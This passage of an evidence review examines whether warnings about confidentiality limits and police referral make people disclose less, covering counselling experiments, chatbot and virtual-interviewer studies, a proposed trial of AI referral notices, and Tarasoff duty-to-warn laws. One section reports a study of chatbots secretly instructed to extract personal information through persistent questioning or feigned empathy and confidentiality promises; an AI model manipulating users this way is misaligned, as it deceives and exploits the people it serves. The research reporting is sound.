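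An experiment by Taube and Elwork (1990) came closer to real treatment because its participants were adults already in outpatient psychotherapy. Brosig (1996) describes it in *Mandatory Child Abuse Reporting*, a dissertation that reviews much of this research. Before an interview about sensitive subjects, some patients received limited information about when a therapist may break confidentiality, and others received extensive information. The better-informed patients admitted to fewer socially unacceptable sexual thoughts and behaviours, and to less punishment and neglect of children.

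In Taube and Elwork's experiment, patients who knew more about the limits of confidentiality admitted to less child neglect, which the law may require a therapist to report. Of the counselling results, this one most resembles the worry about AI referrals. Taube and Elwork concluded that laws with this effect hinder treatment and fail to protect society. That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed, because it didn't count how many children had been helped by a report.

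Other studies asked only about willingness to disclose. Nowell and Spruill (1993), in *If It's Not Absolutely Confidential, Will Information Be Disclosed?*, found that college students who expected absolute confidentiality were more willing to disclose than those who learned of its limits. Kremer and Gesten (1998), in *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients' Willingness to Self-Disclose*, studied psychotherapy clients and potential clients. They used three descriptions: the standard limits of confidentiality in therapy, a rationale for accepting limited confidentiality, and the information that managed care typically requires. Managed care is an American arrangement in which an insurer oversees the treatment it pays for. Both groups were less willing to disclose under managed care than under the standard limits.

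Kremer and Gesten compared the standard limits on confidentiality, which cover exceptional situations such as danger to someone, with managed care, which routinely sends information to an outsider. Nobody in either condition expected absolute secrecy. AI companies combine both kinds of disclosure, because they refer very few users to the police but scan everyone's conversations. The result suggests that scanning could inhibit people even if they thought they would never be referred.

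### Counselling warnings that changed nothing

Muehleman, Pickens and Robinson (1985) invited mildly depressed undergraduates to a single exploratory session of individual therapy and varied the consent form. A short form gave minimal information about the limits of confidentiality, and a long form gave more detail. A third version combined the long form with a statement that encouraged students to open up and explained the benefits. According to Brosig, the detailed warning didn't inhibit disclosure, and the students who also received the encouragement disclosed more.

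Haut and Muehleman (1986) ran a similar experiment with single mothers and found that making the warning clearer and more specific had no effect on how much the mothers disclosed. Clinical psychologists asked to predict the result expected each increase in clarity to reduce disclosure. They were wrong, at least for these interviews, which is a reason to be cautious about confident predictions of how AI users will react.

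A group that included the psychologist Jack McGuire produced several null results. Kobocow, McGuire and Blau (1983) read 74 true-or-false statements to 90 seventh- and eighth-graders, some of whom were told that their teachers and principal would receive the answers. Brosig counts this as a failure to find an effect, while a later thesis from the same group calls it weak support for one. *The Influence of Confidentiality Conditions on the Amount of Self Disclosure* (1981), a thesis supervised by McGuire that probably reports the same experiment, concluded that the warning influenced behaviour but might affect boys and girls differently. McGuire, Graves and Blau (1985) interviewed 96 undergraduates, varying how many people at the university would have access to a transcript, and found no effect on how deeply the students disclosed.

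Thwing (1984), in *The Effect of Differential Levels of Assumed Confidentiality on Amount of Self-Disclosure*, tried to study people more like clinical patients. She screened students for trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious, and kept 96 who scored far above or far below average. The anxious students averaged 54.6 on the scale, higher than the published average of 46.6 for male psychiatric patients. Interviewers then gave each student a strong assurance of confidentiality, a weak one or none, and read out 75 questions.

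The assurances made no significant difference in either group. Anxious students scored slightly higher on disclosure under the weak assurance (2.79) than under the strong one (2.59), the opposite of what Thwing had predicted.

One study even found a benefit when a therapist described the limits of confidentiality. Sullivan, Martin and Handelsman (1993) had undergraduates read a transcript of a therapist talking with a client. Those whose transcript included a discussion of risks, alternative treatments and confidentiality limits rated the therapist as more trustworthy and more expert, and were more willing to see that therapist themselves. Any of these subjects could have caused the effect.

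| Study | Participants | What the warned group heard or read | Measure | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woods and McNamara | 60 undergraduates | Other researchers would have access; a summary might enter a university file | Observed | Lower |
| Taube and Elwork | Psychotherapy outpatients | Extensive information on limits | Observed | Lower |
| Kobocow and colleagues | 90 seventh- and eighth-graders | Teachers and principal would get the answers | Observed | None, or weak |
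| Thwing | 96 students with high or low anxiety | A weak assurance | Observed | None |
| McGuire and colleagues | 96 undergraduates | Faculty, graduate students and university staff would have access | Observed | None |
| Muehleman and colleagues | Mildly depressed undergraduates | Detailed limits | Observed | None; higher with encouragement |
| Haut and Muehleman | Single mothers | Increasingly specific limits | Observed | None |
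| Nowell and Spruill | College students | Limits instead of absolute confidentiality | Stated | Lower |
| Kremer and Gesten | Clients and potential clients | Managed care's requirements | Stated | Lower |

### Why some warnings worked and others didn't

Both studies in the table that asked about willingness found a drop, but only two of the seven that recorded actual answers clearly found one. People may overestimate how cautious they would be, because a question about willingness makes them think only about the warning, whereas in an interview someone is sitting opposite them, waiting for an answer.

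Many participants also did not believe the warning. When Thwing questioned her students afterwards, 91% said they had thought their answers would be confidential, although only a third had heard a strong assurance. Some had misheard or forgotten. Of the 16 students she questioned in the group that heard nothing about confidentiality, 7 either remembered a promise that nobody had made or had assumed one. But most of those who heard the weak assurance could recall it correctly, and nearly all of them still expected privacy. Several explained that this was a psychology experiment approved by the psychology department.

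Trust in the setting can therefore outweigh a warning, and therapy patients have a lot of that trust. Appelbaum, Kapen and colleagues (1984), in *Confidentiality*, interviewed 58 psychiatric outpatients and found that only six had ever worried that their therapist might talk to others without permission. It is unclear how much of this trust users extend to AI companies. A user who thinks of the assistant as a private notebook might ignore a warning, as Thwing's students did, while one who already distrusts technology companies might take it more seriously than the company intended.

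The effect of a warning also depends on the questions, because people have a reason to hold back only if an honest answer could cause trouble. Thwing took part of her questionnaire from scales that personality tests use to detect people who present themselves too favourably, and honest answers to these rarely get anyone into trouble. Taube and Elwork, by contrast, asked about neglecting children. If warnings mainly silence people with something reportable to say, an average across ordinary students would show very little effect, even if the few with a serious secret withheld it.

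Who would find out also matters. Of the outpatients Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed, only 5% objected to their therapist consulting another therapist without permission, but 43% objected to disclosure to a court and 76% to an employer. This may help to explain the null result of McGuire and colleagues, whose warning concerned disclosure to faculty, graduate students and university staff, who resemble another therapist more than an employer. The explanation is harder to apply to the schoolchildren whose answers would go to their teachers and principal, although Kobocow and colleagues suspected that the children had assumed confidentiality anyway.

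The interviewer's manner can affect disclosure more than the promise of confidentiality does. Thwing had two interviewers use the same script, and students disclosed significantly more to the one she thought was warmer. The difference between the interviewers (2.49 against 2.27) was larger than any difference between the confidentiality statements. AI assistants are usually warm and patient, so a user might keep talking after a warning that would have ended a conversation with a stiffer listener.

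The experiments were small. With 96 people in three groups, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider fairly large. Most of the counselling studies could easily have missed the effect of a warning that made one person in ten hold back, so their null results don't show that warnings are harmless.

### When reassurance arouses suspicion

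Survey researchers have run much larger experiments to test whether a promise of confidentiality persuades more people to respond. In *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of the experimental literature, Singer, von Thurn and Miller (1995) found no support for the general idea that stronger assurances improve response. Assurances did help when the questions were sensitive, and this small effect remained after they controlled for other variables.

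Dillman, Singer and Clark sent census questionnaires to a national sample of 30,000 households with one of two prominent confidentiality assurances. The choice of assurance did not significantly affect the return rate, but a notice that the law required an answer raised it significantly. The census short form asks for little that anyone would hide, whereas Singer had earlier varied the assurance in interviews that covered mental health, sex, drinking and drug use. Few people refused to answer any question, but those given an assurance of absolute confidentiality were less likely to skip the most frequently skipped questions, all of which concerned behaviour rather than attitudes.

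Promises of confidentiality don't help with ordinary questions, partly because they lead people to expect sensitive ones. Someone who opens a survey about shopping and reads three sentences about encryption and legal safeguards may wonder what questions are coming. In *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys: Reassurance or Threat?* (1992), Singer, Hippler and Schwarz found that people who read a more elaborate assurance expected more sensitive questions and were less willing to take part. When the questions are obviously sensitive from the start, a promise doesn't change what people expect and can reassure them as intended.

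John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) ran four experiments, reported in *Strangers on a Plane*, on what leads people to reveal private information. They asked people online whether they had done various embarrassing or unethical things. People admitted to more of them on a site that looked frivolous and unprofessional than on one that looked like a university survey, even though an amateurish site is, if anything, riskier. The difference shrank when the researchers first prompted participants to think about privacy. It seems that the professional design reminded people about privacy and the frivolous one let them forget it.

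In their review of earlier research, Appelbaum and colleagues describe an older comparison that shows how much a prompt can change actual decisions. A community mental health centre asked two groups of patients for permission to release the same information about them to the same state agencies. The first group was simply asked, and everyone agreed. The centre explicitly gave the 363 patients in the second group the option to refuse, and 65% did.

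Given these results, where a warning appears matters as much as its wording. A person who types "I keep thinking about hurting my brother" already knows the subject is sensitive, so a clear statement about when the company would and wouldn't call the police might reassure him. The same statement above a conversation about a birthday cake could worry a user who had no such concern. If the notice appears right after the sentence about the brother, he may think the sentence has just triggered a report, however reassuring the text.

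*Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, by Couper, Singer and colleagues, found that under normal survey conditions, information about the risk that someone could identify a respondent made little difference to stated willingness in online scenarios or to actual participation in a mail survey. People became less willing when the researchers spelled out what harm might follow. A privacy policy that reserves the right to "share information with authorities" resembles the information about risk, while a news story about a woman who was arrested after writing to Claude is much closer to the description of harm.

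### Soldiers who had something to lose

Most participants so far were healthy students or members of the public answering questions of little consequence. Two studies of military personnel are closer to the situation of a person in crisis, because some participants were unwell and could expect an honest answer to affect how others treated them.

Anestis and Green (2015), in *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, gave 789 members of the US National Guard two measures of current suicidal thoughts. The soldiers knew that their answers to the first, which was part of a risk assessment, could lead to a referral to on-site military mental health staff, and that nobody would report their answers to the second. On the first measure, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4% on the second.

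Those percentages come to about 74 and 47 soldiers. Of the 74 who reported suicidal thoughts when no referral could follow, 61.5%, or about 45, denied them on the other measure. About 18 others reported suicidal thoughts only where a referral was possible. A few of them may have wanted the help, but others probably answered the two measures inconsistently, as some of the 45 must have done too. Anestis and Green also didn't vary the order of the measures, so the order could account for part of the gap.

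Even so, the study measured something very close to the ratio missing from the argument about referral. Disclosure with referral was 64% of disclosure without it. If people planning violence reacted as these soldiers did, referral would still prevent more harm than no referral where talking and referral each prevent 10% of it, because the break-even ratio there is 0.53. Referral would prevent less harm than no referral where talking prevents 20% and referral 10%, because the break-even ratio there is 0.71. The comparison is loose, since a soldier who admits to suicidal thoughts risks a career, while someone who admits to planning violence risks prison. The soldiers' answers would also have gone to clinicians, whom most people fear less than the police.

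Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, surveyed 611 British military personnel in Iraq in early 2009. They alternately handed out two versions of a questionnaire, one anonymous and one asking for a name, service number and home address. They told everyone that no commander would see an individual's answers and that the team would refer nobody for care.

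| What respondents reported | Named form | Anonymous form |
|---|---|---|
| Probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| PTSD symptoms just below that threshold | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Symptoms of common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% |
| Belief that seeking help would make them look weak | 34.2% | 46.6% |

The difference for common mental disorders could have been due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. The figures for probable PTSD are based on only five people who used the named form and fifteen who used the anonymous one, and Fear and colleagues did not adjust for the many comparisons they made. They were puzzled that the effect appeared for PTSD but not for more common problems, and suggested that soldiers may see PTSD as a greater sign of weakness.

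If the result is real, it supports Penney's view that being identifiable can inhibit people even when they face no penalty. The British personnel were promised that nobody would act on their answers, but some still seem to have held back when their names were on the form. People who use an AI assistant through an account in their own name are just as identifiable.

### From a student in a laboratory to a person in crisis

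Appelbaum and colleagues doubted that findings from hypothetical situations generalise to actual ones, and later results give them some support. But hypothetical studies could either overstate or understate the effect of a warning. A calm student who imagines being a patient may exaggerate how much a warning would matter, because she doesn't feel the need to talk. Thwing's anxious students disclosed much more than her calm ones under every assurance (2.72 against 2.03 on average), perhaps because talking relieved them or because they had more to admit. Someone frightened by his own thoughts might disregard a warning that he would have taken seriously when calm.

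The calm student also has less to lose, because she won't face a police visit, an involuntary hospital stay or a custody dispute over something she only imagined. In the two studies of people with real secrets, by Taube and Elwork and by Anestis and Green, participants disclosed less when they knew more about the consequences or had more reason to expect them. These findings are a better guide to a person in crisis than the null results from students, but they come from only two studies, and neither tested whether people planning to attack someone would talk about it.

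All the counselling interviews also began after the participants had agreed to come. Only one of Thwing's students withdrew after reading the consent form, and the interviewer read the questions aloud to the rest and waited for answers. This design can show whether people say less, but not whether they stay away. In the trial by Ford and colleagues, where adolescents could say they wouldn't return, promises of confidentiality raised willingness to return by 14 percentage points and willingness to disclose by about half as much. Users of an AI assistant can leave even more easily, because they have no appointment to cancel or interviewer to disappoint and can close the window at any time.

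## Experiments on what people tell a chatbot

The counselling experiments used human interviewers, so participants always knew somebody was listening. Someone typing to an AI assistant may believe nobody is listening. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested how much that belief matters.

### A listener in the next room

The interviewer was an animated figure on a screen that asked questions aloud, nodded at the answers and offered sympathy. It began with small talk, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with happier subjects. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled the figure. They told the others that it was "like a puppet", operated by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. They told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity.

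In each group, a hidden operator controlled the figure for some people and software controlled it for the rest, so the researchers could separate the effect of having a listener from the effect of believing there was one.

Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* gives the sample as 239 adults. The detailed figures come from *It's Only a Computer*, a conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment. After the interview, participants who believed a computer operated the figure interviewing them averaged 16.5 on a scale of fear of being judged, compared with 18.6 for those who believed a person did. They also averaged 56.3 on impression management, the tendency to present oneself in a flattering light, compared with 59.8. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 3% and 5% of the time, respectively. Whether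 a person actually operated the figure had no significant effect on either score.

The effect is probably smaller than the paper suggests. Gratch and colleagues report a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. They also excluded at least 64 people, more than a quarter of the sample, who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the figure. Excluding them makes sense in a study of belief, but people who believe a story about a hidden operator may differ from those who believe one about a computer, so the comparison was no longer strictly randomized.

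Both scores describe how people felt rather than what they revealed. The journal article by Lucas and colleagues went further by having observers rate the interviews. People who believed in the computer seemed more willing to disclose and showed more sadness on their faces, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*

This experiment is among the closest to the belief at issue in AI referrals, because only the supposed audience changed while the face, voice and questions stayed the same. One participant complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." At worst, the supposed listener could form a bad opinion of participants, whereas staff at an AI company can call the police, which should make people more guarded.

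Staff at an AI company also read flagged chats later, whereas the supposed operator was listening live. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which people seal their written answers in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will eventually read what they wrote. If the same is true of chats, later review would inhibit people less than a live audience does.

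### Virtual interviewers and soldiers

Later studies mostly compared virtual interviewers with people or forms, rather than repeating the test of belief. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The soldiers answered three questions about PTSD symptoms on an official form that went into their military health records, on an anonymous form, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer. The researchers told them that nobody would watch the conversation and that the recording would stay within the research team.

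The 24 soldiers with complete results reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous form and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. The two forms did not differ significantly, so having a sympathetic interviewer seemed to matter more than removing the threat to a soldier's career. But 24 people are too few to establish that anonymity made no difference, and the virtual interviewer also worded its questions differently. It would also be surprising if anonymity made no difference, since soldiers in the British and American studies admitted to more when their answers were anonymous or could not lead to a referral.

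A second study by Lucas and colleagues asked 126 serving soldiers and veterans identically worded questions in both formats. Participants reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the virtual interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymous form, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The difference was clearer among people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.53 to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. However, everyone completed the form first, and it required a yes or no while the interviewer invited people to explain. Either the order or the answer format could have led people to report more symptoms to the interviewer, regardless of its manner.

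Results from a single session may also not hold over months of use. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which people who repeatedly used a virtual human became more inclined to give socially desirable answers, while people who repeatedly used a text system became less inclined to. Most AI assistants are more like the text system, so their users may become less guarded over time.

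### Privacy policies, editing tools and warnings

Chatbot experiments have mostly tested how people respond to reassurance rather than to the threat of being reported. For *Do Privacy Policies Matter?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gautam (2025) asked 26 people aged 16 to 25 to use a mental health chatbot that spoke its questions aloud. Half first heard a summary of its privacy policy, which promised secure storage, anonymised data and no sales to advertisers. Participants rated how willing they would be to answer the personal questions, from 1 to 5, but didn't actually answer them.

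Average willingness was 3.62 among those who heard the policy and 3.48 among the others, which is not a significant difference. The result is weak evidence about privacy policies because the study had only 26 participants, and Gautam had calculated that it needed 204. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.7. All the participants had also read a consent form promising full anonymity, so the comparison group had already received some of the same reassurance. The policy did not mention reporting anyone. Willingness did fall as questions became more sensitive, from 3.68 for the least sensitive to 3.14 for the most.

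*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) recorded what 188 Americans typed when a chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden it. One group submitted the transcript unedited. Another could edit it first, and a third could edit it using software that highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements. Both editing groups knew before they started that they would be able to edit.

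| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Identifying details per message, final version | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Average words per message | 17.7 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| Quality of answers (0–8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

The software's suggestions led people to remove about 41% of the identifying details from their transcripts, usually by replacing a name or a date with a generic label. People who edited without suggestions added slightly more identifying details than they removed. The three groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their answers or in how comfortable they felt.

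These results suggest that people will remove names when someone points them out and still tell the rest of the story. But fear does not seem to have driven the editing, because everyone in both editing groups also agreed to give the researchers the unedited transcript. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were lower than they would be with medical conditions or illegal activity. They put the controls after the interview, and mention chilling effects as a risk of reminders that appear during a conversation.

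In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT with a panel that opened when a user tried to send a message containing details such as a name, address or phone number. The panel warned the user and offered to remove the detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a false one. Ten computer science students worked through tasks such as drafting emails and summarising documents, first without the panel and then with it.

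The students concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy until they had the panel, when they took more steps to protect the information. All ten used the panel in their second session, so practice may account for some of the change. The personal details also came from the researchers' materials rather than the students' own lives. The same team's *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes surveys before and after the sessions that asked students what they considered sensitive and how they could protect it. Both papers deal with careless sharing of data rather than the fear of being reported for a confession.

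Tools like this could still affect referrals. If a man removes his brother's name from a message about hurting him, the company loses the detail that would identify the person in danger, though it can identify the man from his account.

People may also confide more in a chatbot that seems to keep no record of them. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared two chatbots, one that presented itself as a companion that remembered past conversations and one that presented itself as a stranger each time. Participants had two conversations on different days, one about emotions and one about facts. When the emotional conversation came first, those talking to the stranger felt more comfortable disclosing, and some said it offered anonymity and less judgement. The difference disappeared when the factual conversation came first. Some familiarity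 seems to make a chatbot's memory less unsettling, which may be why regular users forget that an assistant stores what they say.

### When a friendly manner outweighs caution

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, tested whether a chatbot could be designed to extract personal information. It randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with one of four sets of hidden instructions. An ordinary chatbot only conversed. A direct one asked for personal information at every turn, and a third did so after giving the user something useful. A "reciprocal" chatbot also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality. Participants initially knew only that the study concerned their experience with a chatbot.

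All three extractive chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than the ordinary one. The direct chatbot and the useful chatbot obtained the most, but users considered them riskier and more often reported giving them false or incomplete answers. One user said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The reciprocal chatbot obtained less than those two, but users trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and rarely reported lying to it.

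Zhan and colleagues checked participants' reports of lying against the recruitment platform's demographic records. They confirmed that 40 people in a sample of those who admitted lying had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or useful chatbots, four to the reciprocal one and three to the ordinary one.

People may also answer questions in conversation that they would leave blank on a form. When the researchers asked people to fill in a form in return for a more personal chat, 24% disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of those who used an extractive chatbot.

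This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can outweigh users' caution, but not that empathy alone does so. The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal information, which probably explains much of the gap between it and the others. The reciprocal chatbot combined warmth with a promise of confidentiality, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The most common disclosures were ages, hobbies and countries, which few people fear the police will see.

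Interviews with users suggest that empathy encourages more intimate disclosures too. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, in some cases about grief or trauma. Knowing that a company runs the chatbot may not counteract this effect. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), six participants knew that a company runs the assistant, but none said their concerns about the company shaped what they told the assistant about their disability.

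The false answers also show what a chilling effect might look like. Penney predicted that people who feel watched will keep talking but hide the real problem. Many users of the direct chatbot did something similar when they invented a name or gave a continent instead of a country. A company that counted only messages would miss these evasions.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Searches of arXiv and PubMed on December 6, 2026, found no experiment in which researchers told users an assistant might report them and then measured what the users said. Companies may have run such tests privately, and researchers may have published one elsewhere. A participant in *Automated Digital Safety Planning Interventions for Young Adults*, a study of suicide-prevention tools, expressed a similar worry, wanting to know that texts "would not be traced back to me or reported to someone."

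An experiment would be more informative than the surveys Cheon and colleagues suggested, because people may not know how they would react.

A university would run its own support assistant for a month, with the same real referral policy for every participant. Trained staff would review flagged conversations and contact the police only about a serious and imminent threat to another person. Clinicians would handle conversations about suicidal thoughts. Every participant could open the full policy through a link, as users of commercial assistants can, but the notice above the chat would vary at random.

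| Notice above the chat | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The assistant can make mistakes | Comparison group |
| Staff may read flagged conversations | The effect of being watched |
| We may share conversations with the authorities | The effect of a vague warning |
| We contact the police only about a serious, imminent threat to another person, and never about suicidal thoughts | The effect of a narrow rule |

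All four notices would be true, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

The trial should recruit people who have something to hold back, since a warning may have no effect on those who don't. A few weeks before the trial, a separate organisation would survey a large group of adults, asking whether they had recently had thoughts of hurting someone. The survey would be anonymous, with responses linked only by a code. Those who said yes but had no plan to act could take part. The assistant would later raise the same subject with every participant.

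The main outcome would be the share of participants who tell the assistant about these thoughts. Dividing the warned group's share by the comparison group's gives the ratio *d*₁/*d*₀ that the argument about referral depends on. Anyone who closes the window after reading the notice would count as not disclosing. The researchers would also record how often people return, whether they accept an offer of counselling, and whether their answers contradict the earlier survey. To measure displacement, they could offer a version that runs on the participant's own computer and count how many people switch to it.

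At the end of the experiment, participants would say who they thought could read their conversations. The researchers should report these beliefs but keep everyone in the main analysis, including those who missed or disbelieved the notice, because real users miss notices too.

If half the comparison group discloses, detecting a fall to 40% in any of the three warned groups would take about 520 people per group, or 2,080 in total. This allows for three comparisons and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. If one adult in ten qualifies, the survey would have to reach about 21,000 people. Detecting a fall to 45% would take roughly four times as many. With 520 people per group, a measured ratio of 0.8 would have a margin of error from about 0.70 to 0.92. That range would rule out referral backfiring in the scenarios where it does so only if the ratio falls below 0.53, but not in the scenario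 where the threshold is 0.85.

The main ethical danger is that a warning stops someone from getting help. Clinicians should be on call for all four groups, every screen should show a crisis line, and the survey should direct anyone with a current plan to immediate support instead of the trial. An independent board should be able to stop a notice if suicidal participants who see it begin to withdraw. Afterwards, the researchers should explain the study's purpose and let people remove their data, as Zhan and colleagues did. They should also direct people in distress to professional help, as *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* did after an experiment with a fictional chatbot.

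An ethics board might require the consent form to explain when the researchers would call the police. Everyone would then have read a warning before the trial began, so the experiment would measure only the effect of a reminder, which is probably smaller than that of a first warning. It also couldn't show how people with a real plan react, since the researchers would exclude them for safety. But it would show how many people with frightening thoughts stop talking about them, and whether a narrow rule silences fewer of them than a vague one.

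## What happened when reporting laws changed

Economists call it a natural experiment when a law or event changes conditions for some people and not others, without anyone assigning them at random. One example is when a state requires therapists to report dangerous patients and its neighbour does not. The rule covers every patient in the first state, including those with a real plan to hurt somebody, whom a trial of warnings would have to leave out.

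The usual analysis, called difference-in-differences, compares how much an outcome changed in states with a new reporting law and in states without one. If the homicide rate rises from 8.0 to 9.0 per 100,000 people in the first group and from 7.0 to 7.6 in the second, the estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two increases, 0.4 per 100,000. This method accounts for constant differences between the states and for changes that affect all of them equally. It fails if something else that affects homicide changes at the same time in only one group.

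### A threat the police already knew about

The most studied change in reporting law began with the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff. The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) sets out the facts as her parents alleged them. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The hospital's director of psychiatry then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him.

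Poddar stopped seeing Moore, and about two months later he killed her. Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her parents.

Moore told the police, which is roughly what an AI company does when it makes a referral, but this didn't save Tarasoff. Telling them may also have ended Poddar's treatment, though nobody can know whether he would have stayed if Moore had kept quiet. The court held that a therapist who tells the police may also have to warn the intended victim.

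In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, the therapists argued that patients who can't count on secrecy won't speak openly. The Supreme Court of California accepted that confidentiality matters and that patients make many threats they never carry out, so it told therapists to reveal a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and to do so discreetly. But it called the damage a warning might do to a patient "uncertain and conjectural", and unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". Justice Clark replied in his dissent that legal and medical authorities had until then agreed that effective treatment depends on confidentiality, but neither side had data on what patients would do.

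### Mandatory and discretionary duties

Most other states adopted some version of the rule over the next 25 years. Under a *mandatory* duty, a victim's family can sue a therapist who does nothing about a credible threat. A *discretionary* (or permissive) rule protects therapists who break confidentiality to prevent violence but doesn't require them to do so. Arizona's mandatory statute applies when a patient explicitly threatens imminent serious harm to an identifiable victim and appears to have the intent and ability to carry it out. Connecticut's discretionary rule allows psychologists to break confidentiality if they believe in good faith that someone is at risk of imminent injury.

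American AI companies are in much the same position as Connecticut's psychologists, and the proposals to extend *Tarasoff* to chatbots would move them closer to the position of Arizona's.

Therapists rarely lost in court over the duty to protect potential victims. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) analysed 70 cases from 1985 to 2006 and found only six verdicts for the people suing. But a therapist who expects to win may still dread a lawsuit, and patients are unlikely to follow appellate decisions.

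### Did duties to warn raise the homicide rate?

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used differences between states to estimate how these laws affected homicide. He concluded that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000, or 5%, which would be 20 more killings a year in a state of five million people. Homicide figures already reflect any killings that warnings prevented, so if Edwards is right, these laws led to more killings than they prevented.

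An earlier version with the same headline figure, by Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, gives the full method. It covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1981 to 2003, and its basic model is:

ln(*h*) = *αm* + *βd* + controls + state effect + year effect + state trend + error

Here *h* is the number of homicides per 100,000 people in one state in one year. *m* is 1 if the state had a mandatory duty that year and 0 if it didn't, and *d* is the same for a discretionary duty. The state effect accounts for some states always having more homicides than others, the year effect for national ups and downs, and the trend for a state whose rate was already rising or falling. The controls include unemployment, income, police spending, beer taxes and a rough index of crack cocaine use. Because the model uses the logarithm of *h*, an *α* of 0.05 means a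 homicide rate about 5% higher. California adopted its duty before the data begin, so the estimate depends on states that changed their rules later.

Edwards ran the model on all homicides and then on homicides by someone other than a stranger, since a patient can only name a victim he can identify. He also dated the start of each law in two ways, from the year it passed and from the first full year afterwards. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from his standard errors.

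| Homicides counted | Law counted from | Mandatory duty | Discretionary duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Year it passed | +6% (0 to +12%) | 0% (−10% to +11%) |
| All | First full year | +5% (+1% to +9%) | +1% (−9% to +13%) |
| Not by strangers | Year it passed | +13% (+5% to +22%) | +6% (−15% to +33%) |
| Not by strangers | First full year | +10% (+2% to +18%) | +2% (−17% to +26%) |

Several of his checks suggest that the effect is real. The increase was larger for killings by people who knew the victim, where the law should matter most. Laws that a state would pass two years later did not predict its current homicide rate, which they might have done if legislators were reacting to rising violence. Duties created by judges and by legislatures had similar effects, and judges in civil cases have little reason to time their rulings to the crime rate. The laws also showed no consistent relationship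 with car theft, larceny or robbery.

The 5% figure is much less certain than these checks suggest. A blog post, *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), reproduced the abstract of his January 2010 draft, which gave an estimate nearly twice as high. Revisions are normal, but such a large change shows that the result depends on how the analyst sets up the model.

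One result in Edwards's tables is also hard to believe. In four states where courts had only signalled that they would adopt a duty if the right case came along, killings by non-strangers fell by about 16%. Chance would rarely produce such a fall, judging by the model's standard errors. But if a firm duty increases killings, it is difficult to see why a signal from a court would reduce them so much. More likely, the method treats chance differences between a few states as stronger evidence than they are.

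The timing of the laws is another weakness. Of the 32 states that Edwards lists with a mandatory or likely duty, 18 acquired it between 1985 and 1991, when crack was driving up homicide in many American cities. His index of crack use combines cocaine arrests for some years with drug deaths for others, so it may miss much of the variation between states. Economists now also distrust this type of model when states adopt a law at different times. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that such a model partly compares new adopters with states that already have the law, which can distort the estimate if the law's effect changes over time.

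The effect is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites UK research that attributes about 10% of homicides to people with recent contact with mental health services. If the US share were similar, homicides by this group would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. He replies that the laws also affect people they deter from seeking treatment, which makes the relevant group larger, though nobody knows by how much.

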